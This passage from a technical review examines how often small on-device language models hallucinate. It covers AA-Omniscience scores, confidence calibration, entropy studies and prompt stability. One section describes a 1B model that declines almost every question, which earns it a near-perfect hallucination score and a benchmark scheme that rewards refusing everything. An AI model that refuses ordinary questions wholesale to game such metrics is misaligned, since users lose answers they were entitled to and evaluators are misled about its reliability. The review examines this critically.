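index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, and partial answers and refusals count as zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be right.

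Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions right. One gives 900 wrong answers and declines 50 questions, while the other gives 200 wrong answers and declines 750. Both have an accuracy of 5%, but their hallucination rates are 95% (900/950) and 21% (200/950), and their index scores are −85 and −15. Accuracy alone does not show the first model's 700 additional wrong answers. The hallucination rate alone is also inadequate, because a model that declined all 1,000 questions would score a perfect 0%.

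Neither measure shows selective accuracy, the share of the model's given answers that are correct, which is probably what a phone user would care about most. It is 5% for the first model (50 of 950 answers) and 20% for the second, more cautious model (50 of 250). SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions, reports it as "correct given attempted". Jackson and colleagues chose the index instead because it directly rewards abstaining.

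### Accuracy by size within families

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed accuracy for several families that include sub-2B models. The list gives no numerical precision.

| Family | Under 2 billion parameters | 2 to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 0.9%; 1B: 3.6% | 4B: 7.8% | 27B: 12.5% |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6B: 4.2%; 1.7B: 6.6% | 4B (2507 update): 10.3% | 14B: 12.7% |
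| Qwen3.5, reasoning on | 0.8B: 1.1% | 4B: 12.8%; 9B: 14.7% | 27B: 21.0% |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 1B: 6.9% | 3.1 8B: 8.1% | 3.1 70B: 19.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | H 350M: 3.7%; 1B: 6.1% | Micro: 9.0% | |
| LFM2 | 1.2B: 4.3% | 2.6B: 5.2%; 8B-A1B: 6.8% | 24B-A2B: 6.4% |

As the capacity studies would predict, accuracy rises with size in every family, except among the largest LFM2 models. The gains are small relative to the increase in size. Gemma 3 27B has 100 times as many parameters as the 270M version and still answers only one question in eight correctly.

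No sub-2B model on the list got more than 6.9% right. The differences among them are mostly real, since a score near 5% on 6,000 questions has a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points. But they also depend on how often each model guesses, because accuracy counts a declined question as wrong, and a model that always guesses gets some right by luck. This may partly explain why Llama 3.2 1B scores so close to Llama 3.1 8B here, even though the larger model did about four times as well at recalling scholarly references.

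The Qwen results support Li's finding that newer small models reason better without knowing more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 4B model scored 27 on the firm's index of general ability, up from 18 for its Qwen3 predecessor, while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience went from 12.7% to 12.8%. At the smallest size, general ability rose from 6.5 to 9 points between Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3.5 0.8B, but factual accuracy with reasoning fell from 5.5% to 1.1%. A drop that large could be due to unfinished or declined answers as much as to missing facts.

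### Hallucination rates from 1 billion parameters to the frontier

Artificial Analysis often publishes a model's index score without its hallucination rate. The rate then follows from the index and the accuracy, both written as fractions:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − index) ÷ (1 − accuracy).

An index of −89 means that wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 89 for every 100 questions, so the hallucination rate must be at least 89% and accuracy can't exceed about 6%.

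The index scores for sub-2B models come from Artificial Analysis' May 2026 comparison and, for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, from *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on MiniCPM5-2B in September and on the larger Qwen models in March. Its August results include Claude Fable 5, which it tested with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test.

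| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers | Date and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, reasoning off | at most 6% | at least 89% | at most 6% | May 2026, not stated |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B | at most 8% | at least 85% | at most 8% | May 2026, not stated |
| Exaone 4.0 1.2B, reasoning off | at most 9% | at least 83% | at most 9% | May 2026, not stated |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 6.6% | about 96% | about 7% | March 2026 (accuracy), not stated |
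| MiniCPM5-1B, reasoning off | at most about 1% | 1% | unclear | May and August 2026, 16-bit |
| MiniCPM5-2B (over 2 billion) | 8% | 22% | about 28% | September 2026, not stated |
| Qwen3.5 4B, reasoning on | 12.8% | 80% | about 15% | March 2026, 16-bit |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 14.7% | 82% | about 17% | March 2026, 16-bit |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 63% | about 75% | August 2026, undisclosed |
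| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | about 59% | 11% | about 93% | October 2026, undisclosed |

The fourth column leaves out partially correct answers, for which no separate counts are available. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. On that version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

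Despite an explicit instruction to admit ignorance, the sub-2B models in the table other than MiniCPM5-1B attempted most of the questions and got more than nine in ten of those answers wrong. Someone asking such a model these questions offline would be safer assuming that any answer it gave was wrong.

The table also shows that ranking models by hallucination rate can be misleading. MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower rate than Claude Fable 5 (22% compared with about 63%), but its answers are right only about 28% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 has a high rate because it guesses at most of the few questions it can't answer. There are far more questions that MiniCPM5-2B can't answer, but it declines most of them and attempts only 29% of the test.

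### A hallucination rate of 1%

In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on Artificial Analysis' list, including frontier models. A user on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page asked whether the figure was a mistake, since the model seemed more truthful than the best commercial systems. A reply on the developer's behalf explained that a small model can reach such a figure by frequently refusing to answer, and that the result did not mean the model was good at retrieving knowledge.

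A hallucination rate of 1% and an index of −1 are possible only if accuracy is about 1% or less. That means at most about 60 correct answers to the 6,000 questions, and refusals or partial answers to about 98% of them. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size from 2024, got 416 right.

Jackson and colleagues anticipated this weakness. At launch, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 on the index and come fourth out of 36. They considered this case rare in practice, because even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. Within a year, MiniCPM5-1B came close to declining every question.

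Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest posture, which is reasonable for questions this hard; a medic, for example, is better off with a refusal than with an invented dose. But the test doesn't show whether MiniCPM5-1B abstains because it detects that it lacks the answer or because it declines almost any factual question phrased this way. Testing this would require giving it the same instructions with questions it can answer, such as the capital of Norway, and counting how many it declines.

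The weighting in the firm's phone benchmark makes the problem worse. Its factual component is the average of accuracy and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would therefore score 50 out of 100, while one that answered 15% correctly and the rest incorrectly would score 7.5.

### Phone-sized models and the effect of training

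Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) presents the first results from that benchmark, published in August, and covers 41 model files with 4 bits or fewer per parameter. The non-hallucination rate was 79% for LFM2.5-2.6B, 33% for Nanbeige4.2-3B, and 24% and 1% for two variants of Qwen3.5 9B. Ornith-1.0-9B had the highest accuracy in the set, at 15%. None of these models has fewer than two billion parameters.

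The smallest of the four models had the highest non-hallucination rate, ahead of the 9B models, and two variants with the same number of parameters were 23 percentage points apart. How often a model guesses must therefore depend heavily on training and settings, not just size. Size limited accuracy more, since no model that fits on a phone answered more than about one question in seven correctly.

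Some of the apparent caution may be an artefact of grading. The grading instructions treat an empty response as not attempted, so a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning can appear to have declined to answer. Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning hit the benchmark's 16,000-token limit in 29% of its responses. That figure covers all five tests in the set, and long reasoning is more likely on mathematics problems than on short factual questions, but responses cut off at the limit could still account for part of the gap between the two variants.

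Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (May 2026) provides a more direct comparison, though the company measured its own models. It compares the model named in the title with its predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B, which also has about 8 billion parameters in total. For the newer model, Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some outputs over others, to encourage the model to decline questions beyond its reliable knowledge.

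| | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 92.5% | 36.5% |
| Index | −78.4 | −24.7 |
| Right when it answers (approximate) | 8% | 21% |

The number of wrong answers fell from about 86 to 33 per 100 questions, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that training can change how often a model guesses without changing its size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the abstention stage, because the newer model was also trained on three times as much text (38 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion) and always reasons before it answers. When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong about four times in five.

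Comparing models of different sizes with roughly the same training supports the same conclusion. The hallucination rate was 80% for Qwen3.5 4B and 82% for the 9B version. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B an index of −42. If that score belongs to the reasoning version, which had an accuracy of 21.0%, its hallucination rate was also about 80%. Over this range, larger models gave more correct answers but were no better at abstaining when they could not answer correctly. GPT-5 at medium effort also has a hallucination rate of about 80%, and its index is much better, at −10, because its accuracy is 39%.

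In the Gemma 4 family, the hallucination rate does not consistently rise or fall with size. Liquid AI measured 85% for E2B (5.1 billion parameters in total), 64% for E4B (8 billion) and 89% for 26B-A4B. Accuracy rose with size, from 7.0% to 8.1% to 14.4%. Across open models in general, Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

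MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, declines nearly every question. The models that decline most questions and still answer 8 or 9% correctly all have more than two billion parameters, though MiniCPM5-2B has only slightly more. A 1B model might match them with suitable training, but it would have to separate a smaller number of correct answers from a larger number of wrong ones.

### Everyday questions and longer answers

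AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge, such as the heating value of coke, that few people will ask a phone about. Small models do much better on common facts. Gemma 3 1B correctly answered 81% of the easiest questions in Li's study but only 3.6% of those in AA-Omniscience. A hallucination rate of 90% on expert questions therefore doesn't mean that 90% of a model's answers in daily use are false. A GPT-5 model wrote the benchmark's questions, which are all in English and often based on American or British sources.

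Results can also depend on who runs the test. Liquid AI measured 17.2% accuracy for Qwen3.5 4B, while Artificial Analysis measured 12.8%. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference if both used the full set of questions, because Jackson and colleagues saw very little variation in the index when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. The 4.4-point difference is larger than the gap between Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, so figures from different testers shouldn't be combined in one ranking of small models.

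*Mobile-MMLU* (Bsharat, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions closer to what people ask their phones. It has 16,186 multiple-choice questions on 80 practical subjects, such as first aid, travel planning and parenting. GPT-4o and o1-preview wrote the questions, and people checked them. One question is about how to use a tourniquet when pressure doesn't stop heavy bleeding. Its four options are long, nearly identical paragraphs that differ mainly in whether the tourniquet goes above the wound, below it or directly on it.

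Bsharat and colleagues made the wrong options at least as long as the right one because language models, especially those small enough for phones, tended to choose the longest option. If a test's correct answers are usually longer than its wrong ones, as can easily happen when an author adds qualifications to make them accurate, choosing the longest option earns points without any knowledge. A sub-2B model's score on a multiple-choice test without this precaution may therefore overstate its knowledge.

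The format also forces the model to choose an option, so the score can't give credit for abstaining. The answer key depends partly on language models. Bsharat and colleagues removed a question if GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 all gave different answers, and otherwise used the answer that at least two of the three had chosen.

Both benchmarks test what a model can recall or recognise without a source. When a model on a phone summarises a message or a medical leaflet, the facts are in its input, and it makes different errors, such as changing a number, dropping a "not" or adding a detail that isn't in the text. Limited storage for facts doesn't explain these errors, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience poorly predicts how often a model makes them. Unlike an answer to a one-line question, a long response can also contain many correct statements and one dangerous mistake.

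## Confidence measurements: whether a small model signals its own errors

Most of the sub-2B models tested on AA-Omniscience attempted its expert questions and got more than 90% of their answers wrong. Wrong answers do less harm if software on the device can identify doubtful answers and withhold them. The software can look for signs of doubt in what the model writes about its confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, and the intermediate values in its computation.

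Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, because it takes only a few extra tokens and works through any text interface. But the model generates its stated confidence like any other text, so it may output "90%" because that is a common reply, even if it assigned its answer a probability of 20%.

An app that runs an open-weight model on a phone can read token probabilities with almost no extra computation. When the answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability reflects the choice between the options, but when the answer is a full sentence, it also reflects the choice of words. For example, "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" split the probability, even if the model gives almost none to any other year.

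Kadavath and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In their method, P(True), they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True".

Internal traces include how evenly the model spreads its probability at each step and how its hidden states change. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. An app needs the model's weights and recording code to read them.

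### An audit of stated confidence and token probability

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured accuracy, stated confidence and token probability on the same questions. They used 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five benchmarks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), news topics (AG News), school science (ARC-Challenge) and the ten-option exam MMLU-Pro. They asked every question in five ways: with a plain instruction, with the instruction moved to the front, after three worked examples, with almost no instruction, and with a changed output format, which on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro asked the model to reason step by step. Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt variant, which they call a cell, has 500 questions. The models ran at 16-bit precision with greedy decoding.

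Token probability was the probability of the chosen answer letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters. Stated confidence was the number between 0 and 1 that the model gave when asked for one in a follow-up request.

The paper reports confidence results for five instruct models with 3.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Its audit also includes Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B, but the paper and its appendix report only prompt spread for these three. The paper therefore offers no direct evidence on the calibration of models under two billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, the five larger models scored as follows.

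| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than token probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the test, asking for a percentage, and all five models were still overconfident. For Llama 3.2 3B the gap fell from 60 to 32 points, but only one prompt variant produced enough readable numbers to be included. The paper and its appendix also give different values for the difference between the two expected calibration error (ECE) columns (0.582 and 0.490 for Mistral 7B), so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

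Llama 3.2 3B's letter probabilities were fairly well calibrated and indicated that it was mostly guessing, but the confidence it stated when asked a follow-up question was far too high. For Gemma 3 4B, both measures were far too high. A model that simply lacked the facts would spread its probability over the options, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain Gemma's result, though a preference for certain letters might.

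The size of these gaps depends partly on the test. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, let models reason briefly before answering MMLU-Pro questions. Gemma 3 4B answered 43.0% correctly, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.525. The audit required an immediate answer, which probably lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

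On the four easier benchmarks, the audit found that stated confidence was not consistently more overconfident than token probability. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was usually close to or below that of token probability, though individual results ranged from about 0.32 lower to 0.30 higher. The worst failures came on questions where the model was usually wrong and its probabilities were spread across the answer letters.

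A model sometimes gives no confidence number. On SST-2 with the plain instruction, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2% of its answers, compared with 94% to 99% for three of the four other variants. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out cells in which fewer than 80% of replies contained a usable number. An app can't leave such cases out, so it needs a rule for handling replies without a number.

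### How scoring choices change the result

The audit also shows that a test can make a model look less or more reliable than it is. One cause is how the test defines token confidence. Suppose a model gives 20% to the letter B, 10% to the other three letters together, and 70% to the word "The". The raw confidence in B is 20%, but as a share of the probability given to the four answer letters, it is 20/30, or 67%. Researchers use the same name, ECE, whether they calculate it from raw confidence or from this share.

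Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the ECE with both raw and normalised probabilities for 125 cells, covering the same five models. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.2 in 24% of the cells. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B on SST-2 with the changed output format, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Normalisation can therefore determine whether the same outputs appear well calibrated.

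The normalised version suits an app that makes the model pick from a list. It isn't available for an open question such as a drug dose, which has no short list of valid answers to normalise over. Good calibration on multiple-choice letters therefore doesn't show that software could recognise a doubtful dose.

The other cause is the rule that extracts the answer from the text. On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 71% to 90% accuracy over the four prompts without step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt asked for reasoning, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The relative drop was 72% to 88%.

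The scorer took the first character of each response as the answer, so a response beginning with "Because" would count as choosing B. Responses that reason often start with a word such as "Looking" or "The". Neither L nor T is a valid answer, so the scorer marked these responses wrong whatever they concluded. The models scored lower for this reason, not because they had become worse at science.

Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same responses in two ways. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to each response and making the model produce one valid letter recovered 102.7%, so the models did slightly better with reasoning than without it.

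This kind of fault also distorts calibration, because it makes correct, confident answers look like confident errors. It is a particular risk with models that often break the requested format.

### Stated confidence within model families

Testing whether smaller models are more overconfident requires several sizes from the same family, because families differ in their training. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models ran on a laptop in the default quantised builds of Ollama, a program for running models locally, at a sampling temperature of zero. Each model had to give an answer letter and a whole-number confidence for questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

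In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which cut the score for that strategy to 24.8%.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
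| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Calibration error fell with model size in all three families, except for a slight rise from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B on ARC. Stated confidence hardly changed with size, and its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because they answered more questions correctly, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence.

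These medians also set a minimum for the share of confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more. On ARC, at least half of Gemma 3 1B's answers had a stated confidence that high, but only 25.5% of all its answers were right. Even if every correct answer were among the confident ones, about a quarter of all its answers would be confident errors. The true share is probably much higher.

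The sub-2B models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a coin toss, with AUROCs from 0.477 to 0.531. Larger models weren't always much better. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509.

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores afterwards, but this doesn't help an app choose between answers. Temperature scaling, a common correction, replaces a confidence c with σ(log(c/(1 − c))/T), where σ is the logistic function and T is a positive constant, unrelated to the sampling temperature, that is fitted to questions with known answers. For a confidence of 90%, the logarithm is 2.2, which stays positive when divided by T, so the corrected confidence never falls below 50%. That is too high for a model that is right a quarter of the time. Platt scaling can go lower because it multiplies the logarithm by one fitted constant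 and adds another.

Shen fitted both corrections on 200 questions per test. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. The AUROC stayed at 0.516 because neither correction changes how the answers rank by confidence. After Platt scaling, the model's confidence is roughly 25% for nearly every answer, which matches its overall accuracy but doesn't identify which answers are right.

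### A second family and a second signal

Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison for unquantised Qwen3 chat models on MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The fourth column below adds the ECE to the accuracy. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average.

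| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 91.1% | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 89.8% | 0.584 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 89.9% | 0.691 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 90.7% | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 89.8% | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 92.5% | 0.689 | 0.688 |

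Accuracy nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the sum stays between 90% and 93%. The pattern is much the same for Gemma 3, where the sum is about 95% to 96% for the 1B, 4B and 12B versions and 90% for the 27B, while accuracy rises from 17.5% to 66.7%. This agrees with Shen's result, which came from a different test with different prompts and some different models.

Most of the improvement in ranking came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Below that range, token probability and stated confidence were both weak signals. Token probability did slightly better for the two sub-2B Qwen models, but Tao and colleagues averaged it over the whole response, including the explanation, so it measured how predictable the wording was as well as how probable the answer was. An app might learn more from the probability of the answer token alone.

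The scores for the smallest models also leave out many of their failures. Tao and colleagues excluded responses in the wrong format, up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3 0.6B. With a simpler format, Shen got a usable confidence more than 99% of the time from ten of the eleven models, and 71.6% of the time from Llama 3.2 1B.

Hedging language appears to be a much better signal of error in small models, but largely because they follow instructions poorly. Tao and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, rate how certain each response sounded. The AUROC was 0.763 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.778 for the 1.7B version, higher than the 0.705 for the 32B version. The small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. An app couldn't run the judge on a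 phone, but it could use part of the signal by treating a badly formed reply as a warning, which takes almost no computation.

### Whether smaller models are more overconfident

Within these families, stated confidence exceeds accuracy by more in smaller models because they are less accurate, not because they state higher confidence. A person who sees "90%" from a 1B model and "90%" from a 14B model can't tell from those figures that the first is far more likely to be wrong.

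This pattern doesn't necessarily hold at larger sizes. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares versions of one model with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller versions stated an average confidence of about 99%, while the 70B version was not severely overconfident. But calibration improved with size on some tasks and measures and worsened on others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models by its average squared distance from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Several models did worse than the paper's baseline for calibrated random guessing.

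In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) conclude that size matters little for detecting errors. They tested P(True) and eight other signals on five models. With P(True), Ministral 3 3B had an AUROC of 0.57 on TruthfulQA, 0.67 on the MMLU exam and 0.65 on medical entrance questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gave far more correct answers, had 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 40 times as many parameters as Ministral, P(True) was no better than chance on any of the three tests.

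This is good evidence that a larger model doesn't automatically detect its errors better, but weaker evidence that size has no effect, because the five models come from four developers and differences in training could hide the effect of size. Kapikiran and colleagues base their main comparison on whichever signal worked best for each model and dataset, which inflates every model's score. Even by that measure, Ministral did worst on TruthfulQA, with 0.62 compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the others. Ministral has three billion parameters, so the result can't be extended to models under two billion, where Shen's and Tao's measurements are much closer to chance.

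*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result within one family. With a normalised confidence score, the average AUROC over seven tasks was 0.806 for Qwen3 4B and 0.810 for Qwen3 30B, while the ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.116. From about 4 billion parameters upwards, size seems to improve calibration more than it improves the ranking of answers. The Qwen3 figures on MMLU-Pro suggest this isn't true below 2 billion.

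Post-training also affects calibration, but findings conflict on the direction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were less well calibrated than their base versions, and that presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it could restore the base model's calibration. Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both calibration and ranking in Qwen3 at every size. The studies used different prompts and tests, and neither shows how much of the overconfidence in a sub-2B chat model comes from post-training.

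Base models can be almost perfectly calibrated in the narrower sense of predicting the next token in ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) checked whether tokens given a probability of, say, 70% came next 70% of the time. Across 45 models from four families, the best correction improved the prediction error by less than 0.34%. This kind of calibration does not cover whether a statement is true. It is also little evidence of knowledge, since, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall frequency of each word would be fully calibrated.

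One study examined whether independently trained models of the same size disagree where they are likely to be wrong. Disagreement falls as models get larger, but more slowly than the part of the prediction error that all the models share. In one family, the study's fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. This comparison therefore misses a larger share of the error in smaller models, because limited capacity causes the same gaps in all of them. Using a second model of the same size from the same family as a checker would miss those gaps and double the memory needed.

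### Entropy during an answer

Changes in a model's uncertainty during an answer might reveal an error even if neither its words nor its average token probability reliably does. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded these changes in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as the models answered TruthfulQA questions in free text. They used greedy decoding and reported using 16-bit arithmetic.

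Their main measure is output entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p log p.

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. In the earlier example, with Canberra at 55%, Sydney at 40% and a third token at 5%, H is 0.85. Adeseye and colleagues calculated H at every step of the answer and compared its values in the first fifth of the tokens with those in the last fifth.

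| Model | Tokens generated | Mean entropy | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.124 | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 431 | 0.374 | 0.245 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 360 | 0.570 | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 133 | 0.678 | 0.508 | 0.996 |

Entropy fell during the answer for DeepSeek and Llama but rose for Qwen and Gemma. Adeseye and colleagues interpret such patterns as signs of how a model handles uncertainty, and argue that truthfulness emerges from these patterns. They suggest that very low entropy raises the risk of confident errors and that very high entropy reflects unstable reasoning.

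The study doesn't test these claims, because it doesn't compare the entropy of right and wrong answers. Two researchers labelled all the responses, agreeing on 88% before they discussed the rest, so the labels for such a comparison should exist. Without that comparison, low entropy could mean that the model had learned the fact, was repeating a common misconception, or was finishing a stock phrase. High entropy could reflect a choice between two equally true wordings.

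The figures may also describe only one answer from each model instead of an average over the benchmark's 790 questions. For all four models, dividing the largest KV cache listed by the combined stated lengths of the prompt and answer gives a whole number of kilobytes per token. Llama's 25.375 MB, for example, is 64 KB for each of 406 tokens (46 in the prompt and 360 in the answer). The largest cache across 790 answers would normally come from an answer much longer than average. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Adeseye and colleagues don't describe the data that way. If it is right, a single token with an entropy of 2.376 accounts for about three quarters of DeepSeek's total, and the differences between the models could easily reverse on another question.

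The correlations are just as fragile, because they compare whole models and so rest on four points. Two unrelated measures would put four models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve by chance. Adeseye and colleagues link higher entropy to larger changes in the hidden states, and describe DeepSeek as having the smallest changes and the lowest entropy. In their table, however, Llama has the smallest changes (about 10, compared with 68 for DeepSeek) and the second-highest entropy. Most of the apparent relationship comes from Gemma's change of 1,601, and they acknowledge that the scale of hidden states depends on a model's design.

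The paper's grouping of the models also changes. The abstract calls DeepSeek and Llama deterministic, Gemma exploratory, and Qwen balanced, with "moderate and stable entropy". The paper later calls Llama balanced too. But Qwen's entropy doubles during the answer, so Qwen belongs with Gemma if the models are grouped by whether their entropy rises or falls.

Attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, rose in all four models. At least part of this rise may be due to the answer getting longer, because each new token gives the model one more to attend to and so raises the maximum possible entropy.

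The study tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so it can't show that any of these patterns is specific to small models. It also used only greedy decoding, although developers tend to recommend sampling. Entropy can still be computed under sampling, but choosing a different token can change the rest of the answer.

Other methods use labelled answers to learn which internal patterns accompany errors. Tao and colleagues describe work by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. Tao and colleagues excluded such methods from their own comparison because users of deployed models often can't see hidden states. Hidden states are easier to access in an app that runs open weights on its own device. The developer would still have to collect answers labelled right or wrong from the exact model the app uses, then check the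 AUROC on the kinds of questions its users ask.

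## Stability experiments: reworded prompts, repeated runs and compressed weights

The confidence measures in the previous section each describe a single answer. Another possible sign of error is an answer that changes when it shouldn't. If a model on a phone gives Canberra as Australia's capital one day and Sydney the next, at least one answer is wrong.

A model's answer to the same question may change because the user worded it differently, the software sampled a different token, or a developer stored the weights with fewer bits or ran them on another chip. Greedy decoding removes only the randomness from sampling. Rewording changes the input, and rounding the weights changes the probabilities for the same input, so either can still change which token is most probable.

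A model's answers can be stable but wrong. In one experiment described below, a 2B model kept giving the same wrong answer to more than half of a set of medical exam questions.

### Rewording the prompt

In their audit, Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured prompt spread for ten chat models at 16-bit precision with greedy decoding. The table gives the spread in percentage points over four of their five prompts, excluding the one that changed the output format.

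| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
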